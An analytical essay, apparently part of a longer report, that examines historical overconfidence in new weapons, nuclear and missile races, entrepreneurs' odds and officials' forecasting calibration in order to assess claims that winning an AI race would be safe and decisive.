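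Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, which makes them hard to intercept. The US Army and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin call them "game-changing". In spring 2026, Lin judged that Russia's use of them in Ukraine had not proved decisive. Ukraine had intercepted many, and the rest had done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. Some analysts regard Russia's most-used type as an ordinary ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so its record may be weak evidence about newer designs.

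Lin chose these programmes because people had made large claims for them and most are still topical. He does not count how often such claims come true, so his cases show how people oversell a weapon but don't give a failure rate for the claims.

### Why people promise too much

Lin traces the excess optimism to psychological, cultural and organisational causes. People ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. Weapons programmes are prone to this because officials rarely fund one without some early good news, and people who want a firm answer tend to settle on what they heard first. People also plan around the best case and ignore how similar projects went. Lin's example is a team that promises to shield the continental United States from missiles in three years for $175 billion, roughly the figures Trump gave for his Golden Dome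 plan in 2025.

The American military's "can-do" culture makes doubters look disloyal or backward. RAND researchers who studied Future Combat Systems, an army programme cancelled after at least $19 billion had been spent, found that managers thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. Lin adds that many Americans remember radar and the atomic bomb as having won the Second World War, although scholars still debate how much either did to end it. Kendrick Kuo, whose work Lin cites, argues that innovation is riskiest when a country has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet, because a cheap technical answer is most tempting then.

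The organisational cause is that managers whose programmes compete for the same budget have little reason to be candid about defects, and may deliberately exaggerate to win approval. Researchers who study large projects call this strategic misrepresentation. Outsiders deciding how far to discount a forecast cannot tell whether a manager believes it or is exaggerating, and Lin thinks the effect on the institution may be the same either way. A company that needs investors or a ministry that needs a budget has this motive to exaggerate whether it is building a railgun or an AI system.

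Some of this optimism is useful, since nobody would develop anything if everyone expected it to fail. Lin cites one study which found that overconfident chief executives are better at exploiting innovative opportunities, and another which found that they overestimate the returns on their investments. Both findings could hold for AI, where overconfidence might help a company win the race and also lead it to misjudge what winning is worth.

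### Weapons that kept their promise

In his National Security Journal article, Iain MacGillivray calls short wars an exception. One reader replied with a list of 16 short wars between 1956 and 2020, including the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999. The Kosovo war came close to vindicating Douhet, since 78 days of NATO bombing persuaded Yugoslavia to withdraw its forces without a ground invasion. But Yugoslavia was a small country facing a large alliance and could barely hit back.

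Colonial armies with machine guns won some of the most lopsided victories on record. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led force with Maxim guns, artillery and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 opponents in a few hours and lost about 50 of its own men. Few African states could make such weapons, and in 1890 the European powers had agreed to restrict firearms sales to much of the continent. Ethiopia nevertheless acquired tens of thousands of modern rifles and some artillery, and in 1896 it crushed an Italian army at Adwa. Machine guns had made conquest quick in Africa, but by 1914 every European army had them, and they helped to produce a stalemate in France.

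In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with fewer tanks than its opponents had. The Germans massed their tanks, gave them radios and supported them closely from the air. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses how risky the plan was. French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had recognised it sooner. Hitler's more cautious generals later told the United States Strategic Bombing Survey that his early successes had astonished them. By September 1941 Hitler was confident enough of beating the Soviet Union to order large cuts in arms production. That mistaken confidence came in good part from his real success against France.

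In 1991 the American-led coalition's precision weapons, stealth aircraft and surveillance helped it drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology worked so well because the Iraqis fought badly. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if he removed either the Iraqis' mistakes or the Americans' best equipment.

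### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Did the technology work? | Could the enemy answer it? | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns in colonial wars | Yes | Seldom | Usually conquest |
| Massed tanks with air support, France 1940 | Yes | Not in six weeks | France surrendered |
| Bombing of Germany, 1940–45 | Poorly until 1944 | Yes, for about four years | Surrender after invasion |
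| Safeguard missile defence, 1975 | Partly | Yes, with more warheads | Site closed within months |
| Precision weapons, Iraq 1991 | Yes | No | Iraq left Kuwait |
| Precision weapons, Iraq 2003 | Yes | Yes, by insurgency | Long and costly occupation |
| Naval railgun, to 2021 | Not well enough | Never tested | None |
| Hypersonic missiles, Ukraine | Yes | Partly, with interceptors | None decisive so far |

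Only the railgun failed for purely technical reasons. Most of the other disappointing weapons more or less worked, but the enemy found an effective response. The physicist Herbert York coined the phrase "fallacy of the last move" for the mistaken belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. Lin's main example is MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. American officials assumed in the early 1970s that the Soviet Union could not match it for a generation, but the Soviets did so within about five years and put more warheads on their larger missiles. If a missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, one missile can destroy up to five silos. Each superpower could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, so both had a reason to strike first in a crisis. That danger outlasted the few years' lead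 the United States had gained.

An enemy can also avoid the kind of fight the weapon is best at. Iraqi insurgents did this after 2003, and German industry did something similar when it dispersed its factories. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, Biddle argued that armies survive modern firepower if they spread out, use cover and coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery, and suffer very heavy losses if they don't. On this view, the same weapon can devastate one army and disappoint against another, so its first success is a poor guide to its second, especially if the later enemy is more capable or has seen the weapon used.

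A better weapon isn't enough if it arrives late or in small numbers. Germany's Me 262 was among the most modern aircraft in general operation in 1945, but German air leaders had been slow to see the advantage of jets. The Survey blamed them for relying too heavily on their early lead, and doubted that the jets would have changed the course of the war even if they had come six months sooner.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that new military methods spread more slowly the more they cost and the more armed forces must reorganise to use them, so the first to master an expensive and disruptive method keeps the advantage for longer. Building the most advanced AI is very expensive, which favours a lasting lead, but copying it may be much cheaper, particularly for a rival that has stolen it.

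The political aim also mattered. In 1991 the coalition wanted an army to leave Kuwait, and its weapons could destroy that army. In 2003 the United States wanted Iraqis to accept a new kind of government, and Weisiger points out that it did not fail for lack of military power. The weapons record therefore gives most reason to doubt the second and third parts of the safe-win claim, that a lead will be decisive and will last long enough to use. It has less bearing on who gets there first.

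### Does AI fit the pattern?

Lin treats AI separately from railguns and lasers because it is a general-purpose technology. He says the new generation of defence entrepreneurs distinguishes technologies that supply physical effects, such as missiles, from those that organise things people already have. The shipping container is an example of the second kind, a plain steel box that transformed trade because ships, cranes and trucks could all handle it. Advocates put AI in this group too. They argue that physics limits AI much less than it limits a gun barrel, because software can improve without new factories.

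Lin accepts that software is easier to change, but he notes that most military systems depend on both kinds of technology. Large programs usually grow out of smaller ones, and military testing, certification and secrecy slow them down. The results so far are mixed. AI helps American early-warning satellites detect missile launches, and the US Air Force uses it to predict failures on more than 3,000 aircraft. But Lin also describes an experimental missile-recognition program whose results became public in 2021. Its developers had trained it on a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Marines fooled another system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. These tests are old by AI standards and are weak evidence of what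 the best systems can now do. Lin concludes that people should judge AI case by case.

Lin also cites Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised the programme that became GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. In 1991 a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today the American military worries that it depends on GPS too much. Missile defence has also improved since 1975, and Ukraine has used modern interceptors against the hypersonic missiles that were supposed to evade them. Lin's examples fit the law well, but it is a rule of thumb and nobody has established how often it holds.

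The short run matters most in an AI race because a lead is useful only if its holder can turn it into power before rivals catch up or find a counter. Suppose a country is one year ahead but needs three years to build AI into its armed forces and industry. Its rival will have the same technology for the last two of those years. If people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes, they will overestimate the value of the lead. But Amara's law doesn't support the view that AI will matter little. The sceptics of 1977 were wrong about GPS, and people may be underestimating AI's long-run dangers as well as its benefits.

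The main argument for treating AI as an exception is that it might do AI research and so improve itself, which no earlier weapon could do. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI methods into less than a year. A small lead might then grow instead of shrinking, and by the time a rival could counter one system, it would face a much better one. AI systems might also speed up the design and production of weapons.

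Weisiger thinks that even a perfect intelligence would win less easily than this suggests. Capable opponents avoid being predictable, and even the cleverest player wins only a third of the time against someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random. A side with better weapons can still win a war without outguessing anyone, but Weisiger also points to physical limits. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and an army fighting a strong opponent loses equipment so fast that factory output limits what it can do. An AI system cannot reliably break into computers that have no outside connection. A nuclear-armed rival can still retaliate as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find.

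Weisiger says that he can't judge how likely such AI is. His point about factories weakens if AI makes factories much faster, but his point about nuclear weapons holds until someone can find and destroy nearly all of them at once. The disagreement is over whether building, testing and persuading people will speed up along with research. Past weapons can't settle that, because none of them improved itself. They do show that experts have repeatedly been sure that an enemy would have no answer in time, as American officials were about MIRV.

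Overestimating the advantage of being first can do harm even if no one ever gains that advantage. Weisiger argues that policymakers who expect only a modest gain from being first will have less reason for secrecy and haste, and little reason to attack a rival that is ahead. In his view, the military pursuit of AI becomes destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how soon it will produce results.

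## Earlier technology races

An AI race can be won without a battle, so its closest precedents may be contests to build something first. Historians have closely studied the races for the atomic bomb and long-range missiles, and economists have studied how firms crowd into new markets. In the two government races, leaders sometimes overestimated how well their rival was doing, a mistake that gets less attention in the literature on war.

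### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to support research. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Roosevelt told the man who delivered it that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". In October 1941 he approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project.

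In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable programme. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Scientists continued smaller projects, but the U.S. Department of Energy (2010) judges that Germany was "little nearer" to a bomb at the end of the war than at its start. The Allies worried about a German bomb until 1944, when a mission called Alsos followed their armies into Europe to investigate.

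The original fear was reasonable, since in 1939 nobody outside Germany could know what Hitler would do. The scientists' behaviour after they had better information is harder to defend. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. By his account, other scientists at Los Alamos could have known the same thing, but none of them left for that reason. The project had acquired other purposes by then. In April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, the project's director made an early form of the safe-win claim when he told the secretary of war that if the United States kept its lead, "its future will be much safer" (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

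### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, American officials needed to know how long the United States would be the only country with the atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collects many of their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

| Forecaster and date | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| General Groves, September 1945 | 1952–55, with a normal peacetime effort |
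| Leo Szilard, October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Groves, November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | About 1951 |
| The CIA's predecessor, October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| The physicist Arthur Compton, 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps as late as 1970 |
| The CIA, July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
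| Actual test | 29 August 1949 |

The CIA's forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" over time, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Its analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the test. They repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it (Burr 2009).

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and American industrialists had told him that the Soviet Union lacked the factories for such a project. He was right that both obstacles would slow the Soviets. But he did not account for Stalin's power to impose the cost on a poor population and take factories from occupied countries. He also ignored the Soviet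 spies in his own project, who, according to Burr, saved the Soviets a year or two. Even without the spies, the Soviets would probably have had the bomb before 1953.

The CIA had evidence that its date was wrong. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was making uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. Analysts reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough ore for that, and concluded that the programme was going badly. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals. Steury also blames the analysts' confidence in Western controls on equipment exports. A government that restricts a rival's supply of AI chips could similarly underestimate the rival's progress if it assumes the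 restrictions are working.

### What the monopoly achieved

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. No state has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage by building a weapon first, yet the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, Czech communists took power in Prague in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control also failed because the two governments could not agree on its terms.

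The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. It had few aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again, so the episode can't show what a more ruthless leader could have done with the same lead.

The American nuclear monopoly probably had some deterrent effect. Burr reports that the Soviet bomb made Stalin more confident when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which suggests that the monopoly had restrained him. But the communist victory in China's civil war and the withdrawal of American combat troops from South Korea may also have encouraged him. It is harder to say whether the monopoly kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, since CIA analysts at the time thought an attack unlikely anyway.

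The next American lead was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the first Soviet thermonuclear test came in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. The Soviet device was a less powerful type, and the Soviets did not match the American design until 1955. Still, being first did not give the United States a growing lead.

An AI lead might last longer than the four-year American nuclear monopoly if the systems could improve themselves. The monopoly is still evidence against the simpler idea that whoever first gets a weapon of unmatched power can impose its will. The leader also needs enough of the weapons, a way to use them and the willingness to do so.

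### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials soon feared a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The CIA (1975) traced the controversy to an intelligence estimate late that year that the Soviet test programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. The agency later blamed the dispute on a lack of information.

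*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reviews earlier forecasts of Soviet ICBMs. In 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the CIA forecast 400, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700.

The first good evidence against these figures came in April 1960, when a working group from several intelligence agencies reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. In early 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites. The Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to see, but the photographs showed none, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. That September the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their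 estimate, to between 10 and 25 launchers (U.S. State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, against about 40 American ones.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts concluded that in about 1958 his government had decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better type. They had been more accurate about shorter-range missiles, and the same estimate confirmed their earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of targets in Europe. Their mistake concerned the long-range missiles, the part of the Soviet arsenal that most threatened the United States.

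The United States kept building after the gap had disappeared. John Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up the missile programmes in his first months as president, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 land-based ICBMs. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the 1960s and passed that number by about 1970. It's hard to say how much of this the false alarm caused. President Eisenhower had made the first American ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the armed services would have wanted missiles anyway. The scare didn't start the American programme, but it probably made the force bigger and sped up its construction.

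### Belfield's warning

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who work on AI. In both cases, he argued, talented and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy when the enemy had decided not to race. Their work mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by about five years. Belfield feared that AI researchers would one day back a crash programme because they believed a rival was close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

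Belfield advised making sure that a rival is racing before joining in, being wary of secrecy, and remembering that a programme can't succeed without its experts. Secrecy mattered in both of his cases. Officials pressed Rotblat to keep quiet about why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, and in 1961 the US government gave a classification above top secret to the estimate that disproved the missile gap. Belfield's dates are guesses, and the five years for ICBMs look too high, given the priority that Eisenhower had already set. He also accepted that the Manhattan Project's scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

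One reader objected that two cases are too few to show a pattern, and that Belfield mentioned the opposite mistake, forecasts that put the Soviet bomb too late, only in passing. Belfield agreed that his essay could not show which mistake was more common. He meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people stop and check. He also mentioned other mistaken races, which give a somewhat fuller picture.

| Race | Belief about the rival | What was true |
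|---|---|---|
| US against Germany, 1939–44 | It had a serious bomb programme | It had nothing comparable after 1942 |
| US against the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | It would get the bomb in the 1950s or later | It tested one in 1949 |
| US against the Soviet Union, 1954–57 | It would have hundreds of long-range bombers | It had about 30 of the feared type in 1956 |
| US against the Soviet Union, 1957–61 | It would have 50 to 200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | It had between 4 and 25 |
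| Soviet Union against the US, 1970s | It was secretly developing biological weapons | It had ended its programme |

Racers overrated the rival in four of the five cases, but Belfield was looking for races that turned out to be illusions, so the table doesn't show how often racers overrate their rivals. Accurate forecasts are also less memorable. Gordin points out that in 1964 the United States announced that China would hold its first nuclear test, a few weeks before it did.

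In most of these cases the forecasters misjudged how hard the rival was trying, which is harder to estimate than how many factories and scientists it has. Germany had good physicists and the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles, but both chose not to make the effort. In the 1940s the Soviets tried much harder than Groves thought possible.

The forecasters' own interests affected their estimates too. Gordin suggests that the Air Force predicted an early Soviet bomb because it would be the main service to deliver nuclear weapons, while the Navy preferred a later date. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises Gordin's book, reports that the Air Force was the one institution to get it right. But in September 1961 the Air Force had the least accurate estimate of the Soviet force, still putting it at about 50 launchers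 when the other agencies had accepted 25 or fewer. An organisation that always warns of the bigger threat will sometimes be right, so one success is weak evidence of good judgement.

### Founders who expect to win

Commercial races provide better data, because economists can ask many competitors about their chances. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most by starting a firm. The owners rated their own business's odds of success from 0 to 10, then the odds for "any business like yours".

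New business owners rated their own chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 on average and those of similar businesses at 5.9. A third of the owners were certain they would succeed, and 81 percent put their chances at 7 in 10 or better. Earlier studies had found that at least half of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Education, experience and starting capital together explained about 1 percent of the variation in the owners' confidence, so poorly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

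The study has weaknesses as a test of overconfidence. The question left "succeeding" undefined, and an owner who sells a firm at a profit has not failed. The finding that 68 percent of owners rated their own chances above those of similar firms also doesn't prove much. If a fifth of firms have a 10 percent chance of success, the rest have 60 percent, and every owner knows which kind of firm he has, then the average chance is 50 percent and 80 percent of owners are right to think themselves above average. But the owners' estimates of their own chances would still average 50 percent. Cooper and colleagues found a gap of 2.2 points between owners' average rating of their own chances and their average rating of similar firms' chances, which is harder to explain without bias. Part of the gap could come from the sample, since the typical owner had already survived for a year.

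The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested the same tendency in the laboratory, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, each student in a group of 12 to 16 decided separately whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. The successful entrants divided $50, with larger shares for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. If nine students entered a market with room for four, the other five lost $50 in total, so the entrants as a group broke even.

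Camerer and Lovallo ranked the entrants at random in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or trivia in others. More students entered when skill decided the ranking. The difference was larger in sessions whose volunteers had known in advance that skill would matter, and the entrants in those sessions tended to lose money as a group. The students' forecasts of how many would enter suggest that they expected a crowd, and many apparently thought they would beat it. They failed to consider that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect. Founders of AI companies could easily make the same mistake, since their rivals are also unusually able and confident people who chose to compete.

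People do not always overrate themselves against their competitors. In *Overconfidence*, the economist Jason Collins describes a 2007 experiment in which Don Moore and colleagues found that too many people entered a market when it looked easy and too few when it looked hard. A likely explanation from psychologists is that people tend to overestimate how well they will do on hard tasks, but overestimate how well others will do even more.

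### Which mistake is likelier in an AI race?

That finding suggests how both mistakes could occur in an AI race. Keeping control of very capable AI looks hard, so a laboratory's leaders might overestimate their chance of doing it well and also believe that a rival was close to building it. This is only a plausible guess, because the evidence comes from quizzes and games with small stakes.

Companies probably tend to overrate themselves, because their founders chose to enter the contest and are committed to it. But they can see what rivals sell, which limits how far they can misjudge those rivals. Governments have more reason to overrate a rival, because they worry about secret programmes and cannot easily observe how hard another state is trying. But they can also be complacent, as the Soviet bomb showed. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026), the United States is now making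 both mistakes, by treating China's competing AI firms as a single state project and by relying on chip controls that have not preserved the American lead.

A leader who overrates an enemy's army will often decide not to attack, unless he fears that it will soon be stronger still. In an AI race, overestimating how close a rival is to building powerful AI is likely to make a leader speed up instead.

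Either error can lead to the same choice under the rule that racing is worth the gamble when the chance of a safe win exceeds (C − L)/(W − L). For example, W, the value of winning safely, could be 100, and L, the value of racing and failing, could be −100. C, the value of holding back, depends on whether the rival races anyway. It could be 50 if the rival also holds back and −50 if the rival races.

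If the true chance that the rival will go ahead is 10 percent, C is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50, or 40, and racing is worthwhile only if the chance of a safe win is above 70 percent. Suppose the chance of a safe win is really 50 percent. A government that judges both figures correctly will hold back. One that overrates itself and puts its chance of a safe win at 75 percent will race. So will one that judges its own chance correctly but thinks the rival is 90 percent likely to go ahead, because C then falls to −40 and the threshold to 30 percent.

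These numbers are invented, and in practice the two estimates affect each other. A government with no serious rival can take more time over safety, which should raise its chance of a safe win. But the example shows a limit to discounting for overconfidence. Suppose a government makes both mistakes, and its advisers persuade it to lower its estimate of a safe win from 75 percent to 50. It will still race, because it believes the threshold is 30 percent. To change its mind, the advisers would also need evidence about what the rival is doing, of the kind that Alsos provided in 1944 and the Corona satellites in 1961.

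## Surveys and experiments on how sure officials and players are

Leaders have rarely put numbers on their chances before a war, so historians can't measure how well calibrated they were. Researchers can instead ask the officials who advise leaders for probabilities and check their answers. They can also run small simulated conflicts to see whether the most confident players are the most likely to attack. Both methods lose some realism because participants have very little at stake.

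### When officials said 90 percent

Between 2015 and 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. They were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, though 59 percent were American, and nearly three quarters were serving officers. Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements on military, economic and political affairs, such as that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials estimated the chance that each statement was true, making 63,130 judgements in total. In most classes over 90 percent of the students took part, so the results don't depend on a few enthusiasts.

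Friedman presents the answers as a calibration curve, which shows, for each probability rating, the share of statements with that rating that were true. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line, because 30 percent of the statements rated 30 percent likely are true, 70 percent of those rated 70 percent likely are true, and so on. An overconfident group's curve is flatter, because too few of the statements it rates 90 percent likely and too many of those it rates 10 percent likely turn out to be true. An underconfident group's curve is steeper.

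The share of statements that were true rose only slowly with the probability officials gave them. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true about 58 percent of the time, or 57 percent counting only numerical answers. Statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, and soldiers and civilians did about equally badly.

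| Stated probability | True: officials | True: Good Judgment Project | True: members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| 95 percent | 62 percent | 85 percent | 55 percent |

The members of the public were 775 people who took an online version of the survey given to one class at the National War College. The officials did little better than the public, despite careers spent on the subject. The Good Judgment Project was a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Its forecasters answered different questions and could look things up, so the table doesn't show that they were better judges than the officials.

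Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which measures accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a perfect forecaster gets 0. Suppose an official rates ten statements 90 percent likely and six are true. Each true statement contributes 0.01 and each false one 0.81, which gives an average of 0.33. If she had said 60 percent every time, her score would have been 0.24. If she had said 50 percent every time, which expresses no knowledge either way, it would have been 0.25. She was right that the statements were more likely true than false, but her overconfidence gave her a worse score than if she had claimed to know nothing.

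The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent throughout. Friedman calculates that 96 percent would have improved if they had been less sure of every answer. The statements they thought more likely were still true more often. But the officials who were most certain overall also tended to be the least accurate, so a leader who relies on the most certain adviser will often get poor judgments.

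### A lean towards yes

The officials were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Their estimates were off by 33 points when they said a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, and by 22 points when they said 10 percent. To check that his wording hadn't caused this, Friedman wrote pairs of opposite questions and randomly gave each official one question from each pair. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 pairs they added up to an average of 110 percent, and the total exceeded 100 percent for 244 of the pairs.

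This is about 5 points per question, which is small compared with the general overconfidence. But it resembles mutual optimism before a war, and neither group of officials had anything to gain from it. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If so, a government that asks its advisers how likely an AI lead is to be decisive should expect a higher estimate than the one implied by asking how likely it is not to be decisive. It could ask some advisers the first question and others the second, then compare the results.

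American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002. They asked whether Saddam Hussein was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and found good reasons to think so, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks the analysts might have done better if they had estimated the chances of several explanations together.

### How much the survey can show

Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and Friedman treats their answers as first impressions. He argues that first impressions matter because later analysis tends to start from them, and because leaders sometimes do little analysis. Senior members of the Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

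Most of the questions concerned current facts, and only 2,546 of the answers were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

The difficulty of the questions is a more serious problem. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. A survey full of trick questions would make almost anyone look overconfident. The gap of 33 points describes how these officials answered these questions, so nobody can simply subtract it from a minister's estimate of the chance of winning an AI race.

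Friedman measured excessive certainty, so the survey is better evidence that officials' estimates are too extreme than that officials expect to win too often.

### Analysts who were too cautious

Intelligence analysts have sometimes done much better in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later judged the outcomes. Ninety-four percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes improved the calibration by treating forecasts of 75 percent as 90 percent and forecasts of 90 percent as certain.

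The analysts were most cautious about the hardest questions, the opposite of the usual hard–easy effect, and about the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this may be because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options gives a simpler reason, that it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right.

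Some of the analysts' forecasts were probably easy. One was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war in the next six months, and most countries don't. But a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' accuracy. It again found very good calibration and some underconfidence, in 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words. Vague forecasts don't seem to explain the result either. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts in the first study had no clear outcome, but when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial marks, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

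A study of 99 forecasts from classified American reports of 2012 to 2014 had less favourable results. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each one implied. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to call about 70 percent likely, 8 happened. Of the 22 that seemed about as likely as not, 2 happened. Overall, the implied probabilities were too high, which fits the lean towards yes among Friedman's officials. Some of the error may come from the five analysts, because a critic showed from the same data that their estimates of what a report implied closely followed their own opinions.

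Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, found that forecasters can improve. He examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Almost 80 percent were right, but the early ones were poor. According to Miller's online appendix, only 6 of the 14 forecasts he coded as certain in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of the 31 from 1960 to 1966. Many of the early errors were false alarms about friendly or neutral countries such as Canada, Italy, Japan and Sweden.

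Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. He also considered spy satellites as an explanation, but they had concentrated on other countries. President Kennedy's new political priorities came too late to explain it, since the forecasts were already better by 1960. The sample is effectively smaller than its 199 assessments, because analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of them. A political scientist's separate count in Good Authority found that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong.

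| Forecasters | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students at four military colleges, 2015–23 | 63,130 | Far too sure |
| Canadian intelligence analysts, 2005–11 | 1,514 | Somewhat too cautious |
| American nuclear assessments, 1957–58 | 43 | Far too sure |
| American nuclear assessments, 1960–66 | 156 | Close to calibrated |
| American intelligence reports, 2012–14 | 99 | Expected too many events |

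Friedman's officials were experts too, so expertise alone doesn't explain these differences. The Canadian analysts worked on one region for years, took their time, and had managers who checked their reasoning. The American analysts of the 1960s returned to the same question every year or two and could see where they had gone wrong. Friedman's officials had none of these advantages. Two minutes of reading about earlier classes' mistakes made them more accurate.

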